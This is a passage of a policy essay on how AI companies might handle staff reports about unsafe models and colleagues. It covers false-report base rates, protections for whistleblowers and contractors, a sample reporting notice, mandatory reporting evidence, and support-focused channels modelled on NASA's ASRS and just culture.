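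A later FBI study covered people who carried out shootings between 2000 and 2013. *Portrait of a Shooter*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes how people who noticed worrying behaviour beforehand responded. In 83% of cases somebody spoke to the future shooter directly, in 54% somebody did nothing, and in 41% somebody told the police. The figures overlap because several people usually noticed each shooter. Talking to the person was the most common response, and the engineer might well do the same. The FBI also warned that bystanders may hold back for fear of wrongly labelling a friend or relative as a potential killer. It would be easier for them to ask someone to check on the person.

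Both studies included only attackers, so nearly every warning sign they found looks meaningful. Neither could show how many people made similar remarks and worried their friends but never hurt anyone.

### Most people who get reported are no threat

Most staff are not threats, so even a low rate of mistaken reports can produce more mistaken reports than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are real threats, and that co-workers report half of those five and 1% of everyone else. That makes 2.5 correct reports and about 50 mistaken ones. Roughly 95% of the people reported are no threat, even though co-workers are 50 times as likely to report someone who is a real threat as someone who isn't.

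In general, suppose a company has N staff, of whom t are threats, and co-workers report a share h of the threats and a share f of everyone else. The fraction of reported people who are real threats is then

ht / (ht + f(N − t)).

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Real threats reported | Others reported | Share of reported people who are no threat |
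|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2.5 | 50 | 95% |
| Ten real threats instead of five | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| Fifty real threats | 25 | 50 | 66% |
| Co-workers report every real threat | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| Co-workers report 0.1% of everyone else | 2.5 | 5 | 67% |
| Co-workers report 5% of everyone else | 2.5 | 250 | 99% |
| Co-workers report twice as many of both groups | 5 | 100 | 95% |

Reducing mistaken reports helps much more than making co-workers more alert to real threats, which helps little because there are so few to find. This is a good argument for PERSEREC's short list, since far fewer innocent people copy company folders onto a private disk than seem withdrawn or work odd hours. The last row could describe a poster campaign that makes everyone more willing to report. Co-workers then report all five threats, but they also put another 50 innocent people under suspicion.

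If "threat" means a spy, five in 5,000 is probably far too many. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people, while more than 20 million Americans have held clearances since the Second World War. At about one spy in 100,000, with the example's reporting rates, only one report in 2,000 would be correct. Some spies are never caught, and a frontier developer may attract more of them than a typical government office, but the true rate would have to be a hundred times the known one to match the example. If "threat" also includes people who are dangerously careless with secrets, fifty in 5,000 may be closer.

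Given these numbers, the first response to a report should probably be quick, private and easy to reverse. Suspending everyone on the original list would punish about 50 people to stop two or three. In the teammate's case, somebody could first check whether he had permission to make a backup. If a check like that clears nine out of ten innocent people and no real threats, about 7.5 people remain, of whom 2.5 are threats, and a closer investigation becomes reasonable.

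However, a company can't treat every report as a welfare matter. If the teammate is taking the files to a competitor, a kind conversation next week will be too late. Security staff can stop the transfer and find out where the files went without accusing him.

The example also doesn't show that most reported people need support. Some of the 50 will be ill, exhausted or in debt. Others will just be private or like working at night, and may find the attention unwelcome. So base rates are a better argument against punishing most reported people than for giving most of them extra help. Offering help does little harm if people can refuse it without having the refusal counted against them.

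### How reports about colleagues can go wrong

Asking staff to watch each other for signs of trouble may lead them to hide those signs. An employee who has read that debt is a warning sign may stop mentioning his debts, even to a colleague who would have told him where to get advice. One manager in Wood and Marshall-Mies's study explained the lack of reports by saying that "Big Brother is not the American way". Supporters of reporting can reply that people notice their colleagues' troubles anyway, and that a channel only gives them somewhere to report what they notice. This reply is convincing if the company asks staff to report certain acts they see, but much less so if it asks them to look out for moods.

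Vague rules also lead to honest mistakes. HSToday, a homeland security news site, points out that people misread events in good faith, especially when the facts are ambiguous or second-hand. It recommends asking whether the person reporting saw the event or inferred it, and what might have prompted them to report it when they did. Both questions are easier to ask if the report is confidential rather than anonymous.

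**Foreign-born staff.** After a trip to China in 2012, Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born hydrologist at the US National Weather Service, asked a colleague at another agency for information about dams. The colleague replied, then reported her to security. FBI agents arrested Chen in 2014. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following spring, but the Weather Service's parent department fired her anyway, and she did not receive a settlement, of about $1.8 million, until 2022. We can't know whether the colleague would have reported an American-born scientist who asked the same questions. But before arresting Chen, the investigators who received the report could have found out what she had done.

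*An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) is the only large study of bias in this kind of security system. It examined the records of 976,858 people in the US Navy department's security programme, including civilians and contractors, and found no conclusive racial, ethnic or gender differences in outcomes such as suspended access or a formal incident report. Among service members, it also found no conclusive differences by country of birth.

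Lo and colleagues suggest that standardised and mostly blind procedures may explain this. If so, an AI company can't assume its own process is equally fair, because members of a small security team will often know the person they are judging. The study also covers only official outcomes, so it can't show how many co-workers reported groundless suspicions that went no further. Earlier research that it cites did find racial gaps in Navy promotions and traced them largely to subjective evaluations. A tip about a colleague's manner is more like those evaluations than like a standardised, blind procedure.

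No comparable count seems to exist for neurodivergent staff. The worry is plausible, since an autistic researcher who avoids eye contact, keeps irregular hours and dislikes small talk could match several items on a vague list of warning signs without having done anything wrong. A list of specific acts to report would protect this researcher better than training that asks colleagues to be fair.

An employee could make a malicious report, for example against a rival just before a promotion decision. Good figures on how often this happens are hard to find. Protecting only people who reasonably believe their report is true excludes those who knowingly lie, but a company that threatens to punish "false" reports will also frighten people who are unsure. Checking the facts before telling the accused person's manager is probably a better safeguard, since it removes most of what a liar could hope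 to gain.

A safety critic preparing to report the company can look much like someone preparing to steal from it. The engineer who found the skipped test is unhappy with management, has opened logs outside her usual work, and may want to copy them for a lawyer. A teammate could sincerely report her as an insider risk, and her manager could make the same report in bad faith.

The US government tried to deal with this when it set up insider threat programmes across its agencies in 2011. Under Executive Order 13587, they were not to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The rule is good but hard to apply, because an analyst who sees an unusual download doesn't know what it's for. Senator Chuck Grassley said in 2014 that when his staff asked the FBI how its programme would tell whistleblowers from threats, an official replied that whistleblowers had to register,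 which the law does not require.

A company could adopt the same rule and add a check. If a reported person has raised a safety concern or is in a dispute about one, someone outside that dispute should decide whether to open an investigation. The company should also ask whether it would investigate the same behaviour by someone who had never complained. These steps would not and should not protect a critic who really is stealing model weights.

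### What AI companies do about insider risk

AI companies have good reason to worry about theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. According to the indictment, he copied information into a notes app and uploaded it to a personal account. The indictment also alleges that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work while he was in China. That employee knew something that file transfer records would not show, and may have thought scanning the badge was a harmless favour.

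Most of what companies have published concerns access and monitoring. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would limit access to unreleased model weights and run insider threat detection programmes. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they protect those weights from people inside and outside the company. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for Future AI Capabilities in Biology* that it had an insider-risk programme as well as access controls and monitoring.

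When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described limits on how much data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. The two-person requirement is useful here because it makes theft by one person harder without asking anyone to judge a colleague's character. Anthropic also acknowledged that the standard it was adopting didn't cover sophisticated insiders, such as staff who already had access to systems that handle the weights. In early 2026, when it announced its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, it set a goal of keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders.

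These documents contain little about what happens after one employee reports another. They don't give the number of reports, the share that proved groundless, or the safeguards for someone already in a dispute with the company. Companies may well have internal rules on all of this. Some secrecy about detection methods is sensible, but disclosing that an independent person reviews reports about safety critics would not help a thief. Automated searches make that review more important, because an engineer who opens a test log outside her own project could trigger an alert before she has told anyone why she was looking.

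## What should the rules say to a junior employee?

The engineer who opened that log needs to know what to do next, ideally before an alert goes off. If she works in California, there may be a poster in the kitchen based on *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office that employers can print to meet a state requirement. Its first sentence is 88 words long. She would learn from it that the attorney general has a hotline and that the law also protects someone whose employer merely suspects her of reporting, but nothing about lawyers, anonymity or how long an answer takes. The notice covers only employees, not contractors.

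### What a new employee wants to know

**Does my NDA stop me from reporting?** A good answer would be "No. You can report to us, to a regulator or to your own lawyer." The law on this is patchy, but a company can make things simpler by promising not to enforce the NDA against employees for reporting. *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022), a guide from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, recommends stating in both the NDA and the whistleblowing policy that the policy prevails if they conflict, so that employees don't have to work out which applies. The guide also supports accepting reports that contain trade secrets, which matters at an AI company because most useful reports will contain some.

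**Must I be sure?** "No. Tell us what you saw and what you don't know." Terracol's test of reasonable belief is easier for juniors to meet than ISO's, because it requires only that a peer with similar knowledge, education and experience could agree. That compares the engineer with others eight months into the job, not with a head of research who would have known that another team ran the test. OpenAI gets the tone right for misconduct by inviting staff who aren't sure whether something counts to "tell us anyway".

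The International Chamber of Commerce, in its *ICC 2022 Guidelines on Whistleblowing*, agrees that whistleblowers needn't supply evidence. But it wants companies to make clear that people who report without reasonable grounds contribute to "an environment of mistrust". A new employee would probably take that as advice to keep quiet.

**Whom do I tell if it's my manager, or a founder?** "If it's your manager, tell Compliance. If it's an executive or founder, tell [name], a director who isn't employed here." The rule should name a person because few junior staff will write to "the appropriate committee". OpenAI's policy offers no such route. Founders may have chosen the directors, so the rule should also give a regulator's number.

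Terracol adds that the company shouldn't pass a report to another office without the reporter's consent. Otherwise, a report she chose not to send to human resources could end up there.

**Who will learn my name?** "Only the people handling your report will learn it, unless you agree otherwise or the law requires it. Others may still guess." OpenAI makes its promise about consent only in Europe, but a company could easily make it everywhere. The warning about guessing is necessary because, if the engineer has already asked a friend on another team about the missing test, that friend will know who reported it.

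Staff should also know that anonymous reports are substantiated less often. Terracol cites figures from the hotline company NAVEX showing that investigators substantiated 50% of reports from named people and 39% of anonymous ones. The two groups may have reported different kinds of problem, so anonymity may not explain the whole gap. Anonymous reporters often give their names after a few messages, and the rule could mention that option.

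**May I speak to a lawyer, a regulator or an outside evaluator, and what may I show them?** "You can speak to a lawyer or a regulator without asking or telling us. For evaluators, check the list." OpenAI already lets staff report to an outside authority without notifying the company. The ICC thinks companies should always recommend internal reporting first. That's reasonable as a preference, but a junior employee could easily mistake the recommendation for an order.

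Documents are harder, because OpenAI's policy treats taking them outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", and the engineer can't tell which ones the law protects. A better rule would advise her to describe the logs to a lawyer before copying anything, and then to copy only what is relevant to her concern. For evaluators, she needs a list of people and topics like the one suggested earlier for METR. According to ABC News, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely. OpenAI's staff may therefore now want permission in writing.

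**What happens to my colleague?** "We'll hear his side before we judge him. He'll usually learn what the report is about, but we won't tell him who made it." The ICC recommends telling the accused person the main subject of a report unless this would endanger the reporter or the investigation, and it expects the company to presume him innocent. This could alarm the engineer, because her teammate will remember that she came to his desk at eleven at night. Whoever handles the report should discuss the timing with her before speaking to him.

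**What happens to me, my equity and my visa?** The rules should say, "Nobody may punish you for reporting. That includes your shares and your visa sponsorship." Standard definitions of retaliation focus on dismissal, demotion and pay, so an AI company should name shares and visa sponsorship explicitly. California employers must give staff a yearly notice that covers "unfair immigration-related practices", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Those practices include threats to call the immigration authorities, but protection from them does not guarantee continued visa sponsorship.

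Speed matters because a worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor or leave. Terracol suggests suspending disciplinary action or offering paid leave while the company examines a complaint of retaliation. Either would normally keep the engineer employed, with her shares still vesting, until someone independent had reviewed the case. The company can't promise she will never lose her job, since it may have an unrelated reason to dismiss her.

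**When will I hear back?** "You will hear from us within two working days, and then every month until we finish." The two days come from OpenAI's policy on misconduct and the monthly updates from SB 53. Both are shorter than the ICC's typical seven days and three months. A launch may come before the next update, so whoever takes the report should ask for the launch date and arrange a decision before it. The ICC warns that reporting systems are generally unsuitable for emergencies, so staff need a phone number that somebody answers at night.

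The guides disagree about how much to tell the reporter. The ICC advises against sharing details of the investigation or its findings, while Terracol wants reporters to see the conclusion on each allegation and comment before the case closes. Terracol's approach is better for the skipped test, because the engineer might notice that the investigators had checked the wrong log. The ICC's is better for the report about the teammate, whose health and finances are none of the engineer's business.

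### A one-page notice

This invented notice fits those answers into about 250 words. The company would fill in the brackets.

> If you're worried about an unsafe model, a broken rule or a colleague's behaviour, you can tell us. This applies to everyone who works here, including interns, contractors and visitors. You don't need proof. Tell us what you saw and what you aren't sure about, and we won't punish you for an honest mistake. You can tell your manager, [name] in Compliance, or the anonymous line, [number]. If it's about an executive or founder, tell [name], a director who isn't employed here. If someone could get hurt soon, call [number], day or night. If a colleague seems unwell, you can call [support service] instead. We'll give your name only to the people handling your report, unless you agree or the law requires more, but others may still guess. Your NDA doesn't stop you from talking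 to your own lawyer or reporting to a regulator, and you don't have to ask us or tell us. Ask the lawyer before copying files. For outside evaluators, see [list]. Nobody may punish you for reporting, whether through your job, job offers, pay, shares or visa sponsorship. If it happens, tell [name]. We'll reply within two working days and update you every month until we finish. We'll hear the other person's side before we judge them. You may disagree with our decision, and we can't always share the details. Some of these promises go further than the law, and you can see which ones at [link]. For free advice from outside the company, call [number].

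In the notice, the company doesn't promise absolute secrecy, because a court can order it to name someone and colleagues can work out who made the report. If it promised secrecy and failed once, staff would have good reason to doubt the rest of the notice. It also doesn't promise to delay a launch, discipline anyone or agree with the engineer, because she could be wrong about the test. The company can control who reads her report and when she gets a reply, so it makes promises about those.

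The wording "honest but mistaken" is more generous than the legal standard, which normally requires reasonable grounds as well as honesty. A company lawyer may want the stricter wording, but a junior employee can judge whether she is being honest much more easily than whether her grounds are reasonable. The company could still act against someone who knowingly lied.

The notice also has no warning about false reports. Both the ICC and Terracol would allow penalties for knowingly false reports, and those penalties belong in the full policy. In a short notice, a warning would mostly frighten honest people. In a 2021 survey that Terracol cites, 78% of European companies said that under 2% of reports were abusive. The companies decided for themselves what counted as abusive, which if anything probably inflated the share of abusive reports.

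Terracol recommends telling staff which protections the law provides and which the company offers voluntarily. An intern especially needs to know this, because she may be unable to enforce the voluntary ones in court. The rules should therefore keep the sentence about promises that go further than the law, even though it is the one a communications team would most like to cut.

The last line needs to give a real contact. The EU's whistleblower directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available, so a company in the EU can list an existing contact. Elsewhere, a company could list a charity. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An engineer who doesn't know whether a missing log entry is normal could use it before deciding whether to report.

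The notice has weaknesses. An engineer may not realize that "Someone could get hurt soon" can apply to a launch next Tuesday. Someone who took part in the wrongdoing could also mistake "nobody may punish you for reporting" for a promise of immunity. The ICC points out that such people can't expect immunity, and the full policy would have to explain this.

California employers must now give each employee a separate notice of certain workplace rights at hiring and every year, in the language the employer normally uses with staff, according to Loeb & Loeb's *California Enacts New Annual Workplace Rights Notice Requirement* (2026). An AI company could send its own page on the same day, and it should send it to all employees, not only those SB 53 covers.

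### People the rules often miss

Interns can lose a job offer for reporting, and they would struggle to prove that was the reason. Terracol counts it as possible retaliation if an employer doesn't renew a temporary contract, or doesn't make it permanent when the worker had good reason to expect that. To make retaliation easier to detect, the company could have each intern's manager record a provisional hiring recommendation halfway through the placement. If the recommendation gets worse after a report, someone outside the team should ask why.

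**Contractors** often have two sets of rules. OpenAI tells its extended workforce to report to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI's employees and isn't an emergency. That makes sense for a wage dispute, but it works less well if an agency worker has noticed the agency faking safety ratings, because the worker would have to report first to the party with the most to lose. The company should let contractors come to it directly, and its contracts with suppliers should forbid them from punishing workers who do.

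The law may not fill the gap. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who could claim its protection, and an analysis from the California Legislature lists the "removal of contractors" among the changes.

Data workers, who label training data and rate models' answers, may have the most trouble reaching the compliance office. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm, for less than $2 an hour. Such workers may see a model's worst outputs before any engineer does. An American freephone number may not work from Nairobi, and someone whose screen is monitored can't easily fill in a web form. These workers need a local number, a notice in their own language and a way to report from their own phone outside working hours.

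**Visiting researchers** may belong to a university or be paid by a fellowship. A company can end their access or refuse permission to publish without dismissing anybody. The notice should apply to them from their first day, and their visitor agreement should say what they can tell their university. Otherwise, a doctoral student who finds a problem will probably ask her supervisor for advice and may breach her NDA by doing so.

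New managers need instructions on receiving reports as well as making them. If the engineer tells a manager who got the job last month that the logs "look a bit thin", the manager has to recognise this as a report. Terracol lists that first among the skills managers should learn, and wants staff to know that a manager may offer weaker protection than the official channel.

The two guides differ on what someone outside the official channel should do with a report. The ICC wants them to forward it promptly and unaltered to the people responsible. Terracol wants them to direct the reporter to the right channel, which gives her more control, but the report goes no further if she loses her nerve. For a possible danger to the public, the ICC's rule is safer. The manager should therefore warn her early in the conversation that he can't keep a safety problem to himself. He should then write down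 what she saw in her own words, pass it on that day, and tell her he has. He shouldn't start his own investigation or mention the report to the person who ticked the box.

### Should reporting be a duty?

The ICC lets companies decide whether reporting is compulsory. OpenAI's position is ambiguous, because in one part of its policy it "asks" staff to raise possible misconduct, and in another it "expects" them to report conduct that might break its policies. California's SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under its whistleblowing section, but that section gives employees no responsibilities. A company could add its own duty to report.

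If the rules required the engineer to report, she could tell teammates who called her disloyal that she had no choice. The duty would also make it harder for five people who had all seen the log to each leave the reporting to the others.

But a duty to report also makes keeping quiet an offence. Suppose she notices the missing test on Monday and finds the courage to report it on Friday. Under a strict duty she has already broken a rule by then, so she may decide it's safer never to mention it. If the model later causes harm, the company could blame the junior employee who saw the log instead of the executive who skipped the test.

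A duty to report can also weaken an employee's legal position. Some American courts have denied whistleblower protection to people whose job was to report problems, because they were only doing their work. California's general whistleblower statute rules this out, and Terracol wants company policies to do the same.

Child protection provides some of the best evidence on what a duty to report does. In 2009 Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a New Mandatory Reporting Law on Reporting and Identification of Child Sexual Abuse* (Ben Mathews and colleagues, 2016) compared the three years before the law with the four years after. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the number investigators substantiated rose from 160 to 327.

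The law seems to have helped the authorities identify twice as many abused children, which is a large benefit. But the share of reports that investigators substantiated fell from about 24% to 13%. The additional 1,786 reports a year came with 167 additional confirmed cases, about one for every eleven extra reports. Publicity and training may have caused some of the increase, and an unsubstantiated report isn't necessarily wrong. Accepting more unsubstantiated reports is probably worth it to protect children, but it looks harder to justify for reports about colleagues at an AI company, where confirmed threats are likely to be much rarer and each mistaken report puts somebody under suspicion.

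A duty also doesn't guarantee that people report. American doctors have an ethical duty, and in many states a legal one, to report colleagues who are unfit to practise. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches et al., 2010) surveyed about 1,900 of these doctors. Of those who knew of an unfit colleague, 67% had reported them. The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that someone else was dealing with it. Government staff with security clearances also have a duty to report, but they rarely reported each other's personal problems.

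Danish air traffic control had more success. In 2001 Denmark required controllers to report incidents, but kept the reports confidential and protected the people who made them from punishment in most cases. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an aviation safety group, the number of reports rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the first year. We can't tell how much the duty and the protection each contributed, because they were introduced together. The protection probably accounted for much of the increase, since fear of punishment had been a good reason to keep quiet.

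On this evidence, an AI company should probably make reporting a choice for most staff and a duty in a few cases. Managers should have to pass on any report they receive. Safety staff should have to report a short list of events that take little judgement to recognise, such as a required test that nobody ran or model weights on a private disk. Telling any official recipient should meet the duty, and the company should never punish a junior employee for reporting late. Nobody should have to report that a colleague seems sad or has money trouble.

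### Do clearer notices or training change behaviour?

There seems to be no good study of whether California's whistleblower notice, which employers have had to display for about two decades, has led more people to report. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice at an AI company either. A clear notice could help considerably, because many of the insiders AIWI interviewed didn't understand their reporting system. But research on non-competes suggests that some people would stay cautious even once they knew their rights.

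Trials of training aren't much more conclusive. Kerryn Walsh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 11 trials for *Child Protection Training for Professionals to Improve Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect*. Trained professionals did somewhat better on invented cases, but the evidence was very uncertain, and no trial counted reports in official records. Heather Hensman Kettrey and colleagues (2019) reviewed programmes that teach students to step in when they see a risk of sexual assault. Participants said they stepped in more often afterwards, but the effect had faded six months later. If training on reporting works similarly, a single session in an employee's first week won't be enough. The training should also be compulsory for everyone, so that managers can't use the attendance list to guess who is thinking of reporting.

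A short notice is still worth having, because it costs almost nothing and staff can't use a channel they have never heard of. A company could test the wording by having a few new interns read the notice and asking each who they would go to with a concern about a founder. If they can't answer, the company should rewrite the notice.

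## How can a channel lead to support rather than punishment?

A clear notice may persuade the engineer to report her teammate, but what happens to him then depends on who reads the report. An investigator will probably investigate him, while a counsellor will probably offer him help and may miss that he is taking the company's files home. The channel therefore needs someone who does neither job to read each report first and decide which response it needs.

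### Four kinds of response

No AI company appears to have published a channel designed to lead to support rather than punishment, so the design below is invented and borrows from aviation, hospitals and schools. In it, a small intake team reads every report and can send different parts of it to different people.

| Response | Example | Who handles it | When the case moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a person | A colleague is missing meetings and looks ill | A health or staff support service, separate from security | To urgent action if somebody may get hurt; to inquiry only if separate evidence of a serious act turns up |
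| Repair of a system | A checklist accepts a tick without a test result | The team that owns the process, with a deadline | To inquiry if somebody knew of the fault and hid it |
| Inquiry into misconduct | A manager told the board that a test had passed, knowing nobody had run it | An investigator who doesn't report to anyone involved | To repair if many people do the same thing; help can run alongside |
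| Urgent security action | Model weights are leaving the network | Security staff on call | To any of the others once the danger has stopped |

The intake team starts by deciding what needs to be done first, and the engineer's description is usually enough for that. The team doesn't need to know yet whether somebody broke a rule on purpose.

Security staff can stop a file transfer, but they don't decide whether anyone is guilty. The support service keeps what an employee says confidential unless a life is in danger or the law requires disclosure. Without this promise, an employee who mentioned his debts to a counsellor might find them in a security file, and his colleagues would stop using the service. But confidentiality also means a counsellor may hear about a real theft and not report it. A company that wants an exception for stolen model weights has to tell the employee about it before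 he starts talking.

### The teammate's report

The engineer calls the intake team on Friday morning to say that she saw her teammate copying folders onto his own disk at eleven on Thursday night, that he has been missing meetings, and that he looks ill. The handler asks her what she saw and what she is guessing. He then reports the copying to security and the missed meetings to the support service, without giving her name to either. He and the engineer agree that security will start from its own transfer records, so that the call to her teammate can look like the result of an automatic alert.

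Within an hour, security finds that the teammate had no permission to use a private disk. The folders hold code and test results but no weights. Security blocks further copying, finds no sign that the files went anywhere else, and asks him to bring in the disk. He explains that his father is dying in another city. He had planned to work from the hospital, but the company's remote connection kept failing.

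The colleague knowingly broke a rule, so his manager talks to him about it. The support service offers him leave, and nobody records it if he refuses. The IT team fixes the remote connection, because other people are probably copying files for the same reason. The company tells the engineer that it has dealt with her report, but doesn't mention his father.

Suppose instead that security finds the folders in a competitor's account. The case goes to an investigator, and the company may call the police. His father may still be dying and he can still use the support service, but the response to the files can no longer be decided by his distress alone.

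If the engineer had noticed only that her colleague looked ill, the handler should not tell security. The handler might suggest that she ask him how he is and give him the support service's number. Most people whom colleagues report are no threat, so this would probably be the intake team's most common response.

### What NASA does with pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Everyone aboard died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

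The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided that pilots would report more if somebody else received the reports. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since April 1976.

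Pilots who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) write their names on a separate strip of the form. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA then sends the strip back as a receipt, removes identifying details and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't force them to act.

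The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years; and
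- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. A pilot who hasn't read the rules could therefore confess to something serious, believing the form is confidential.

By its fiftieth anniversary, the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The volume of reports is good evidence that pilots find the system worth using, though some surely file mainly to protect their licences.

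A similar system for AI companies would be most useful for fixing faults. If testing software at one company silently skips a test, other companies may have the same fault, and an outside host could warn them without naming anyone. Removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report could identify a single team. The system also wouldn't help the teammate, because nobody could offer them leave after the host had deleted their name.

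### Mistakes, shortcuts and recklessness

A just culture policy treats honest error as something to learn from and reserves punishment for recklessness or intent. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* (2025) describes a version with three categories that hospitals often use. Managers respond to human error by redesigning the system and to at-risk behaviour by coaching the person. Reckless behaviour, meaning conscious disregard of a substantial risk, may lead to discipline.

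The ticked box in the engineer's first case could fall into any of these categories. Perhaps the manager clicked the wrong line, in which case the company should change the form to require a test result. Perhaps everyone on his team ticks the boxes in advance and runs the tests later, and this time somebody forgot, in which case he and the rest of the team need coaching. Or perhaps he knew that nobody had run the test, knew why it mattered, and ticked the box to make the launch date. He should then be disciplined even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the policy bases discipline on what he did rather than the outcome.

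For cases like these, the psychologist James Reason recommended a "substitution test", which means checking whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If they would, punishing one of them won't prevent the next mistake.

The evidence from hospitals is encouraging but not strong. Mersey Care, a health trust in north-west England, adopted a version of just culture that concentrates on repairing harm. *The last resort* (2024) reports that suspensions and dismissals then fell, staff took less time off and more of them stayed, and reports of adverse events rose. The rise in reporting is the more interesting result, because the trust could reduce suspensions simply by deciding to suspend fewer people. But other changes at the trust may have contributed. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared staff nurses' silence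 and error reporting before and after a just culture programme for head nurses at an Egyptian hospital. It had no control group either, so any difference could also have had other causes.

Some supporters of the idea dislike how hospitals apply it. *Restorative Just Culture* (2024) argues that managers typically get a flowchart for deciding who is culpable, which usually leads to warnings and suspensions. Its "restorative" alternative starts with who has been hurt and what they need. The criticism is reasonable, and it applies to the four-way sort above if the intake team sends every doubtful case to an investigator. Adopting a policy also doesn't end the habit of blame. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) found that a blame culture persists in some health services, long after experts accepted that blame-free reporting works better.

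### Help before a formal report

An ombuds is an independent, confidential adviser who helps staff weigh their options but does not run investigations. The engineer could tell an ombuds about the skipped test without starting a case. The ombuds might explain who receives which reports, help her write down what she saw, or ask the head of releases, without saying why, to check the paperwork for every recent launch.

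The International Ombuds Association's standards require its members to be independent, impartial, informal and confidential, with an exception for an imminent risk of serious harm. They also bar an ombuds from accepting a report on the company's behalf. An engineer who has told only the ombuds has therefore not put the company on notice, and the laws that protect reports to a manager or regulator may not cover her yet. The ombuds needs to tell her this at the start of their first conversation.

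American courts may not protect an ombuds office's confidentiality. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a dismissed employee asked for documents from the company's ombuds office, and a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege that would have let the company withhold them. The best protection is for the office to keep few notes. There is little research on whether ombuds offices prevent harm, and much of it relies on satisfaction surveys of people who chose to use one.

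Threat assessment teams deal with people who frighten their colleagues. A typical team includes someone from human resources, a security officer, a lawyer and a psychologist. The team tries to work out whether the person is moving towards violence and what would change that. The answer is often treatment, a different manager or help with a crisis at home.

The best trial comes from schools. Dewey Cornell, Korrine Allen and Xitao Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools in Virginia to use threat assessment guidelines or carry on as usual, and followed 201 students who had made threats. In schools with the guidelines, the odds that a student received counselling were about four times as high, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high. This is good evidence that a procedure can shift an institution from punishment towards help. It doesn't show that the help prevented violence,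 which was too rare to measure among 201 students. Companies also can't handle adult employees the way schools handle children, whose parents can come in for a meeting.

### Does support reduce insider risk?

The security argument for helping staff relies heavily on *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon University study of three cases in which a disgruntled insider did deliberate harm. The researchers scored each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, closeness to colleagues and feeling supported by the organisation. Scores for support were negative in all three cases, for engagement in two and for closeness in one. The study had no comparison group of similar people who did no harm, so the scores can't establish what caused the attacks, but they led the researchers to concentrate on support.

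The researchers then surveyed insider threat professionals and got usable answers from 23 of about 90 organisations (Moore, 2017, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat*). One person at each organisation estimated how supported its staff felt and how often they committed cyber theft or sabotage. On five-point scales, one extra point of support was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The association with fair treatment was weaker (slope −0.35).

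The researchers didn't ask the staff themselves. The same professional supplied both estimates, so someone who thought badly of their employer could have rated it poorly on both. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. Theft could also lead companies to impose harsh controls that make staff feel unsupported, rather than lack of support leading to theft. Moore and colleagues called the work exploratory and didn't generalise from it.

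They also simulated a workforce of about 1,000 people over 20 years. Attacks fell from about six to about three when staff became dissatisfied 50% less often and recovered 50% more often. But the simulation assumed that a fixed share of disgruntled staff attack each year, so fewer disgruntled staff necessarily meant fewer attacks.

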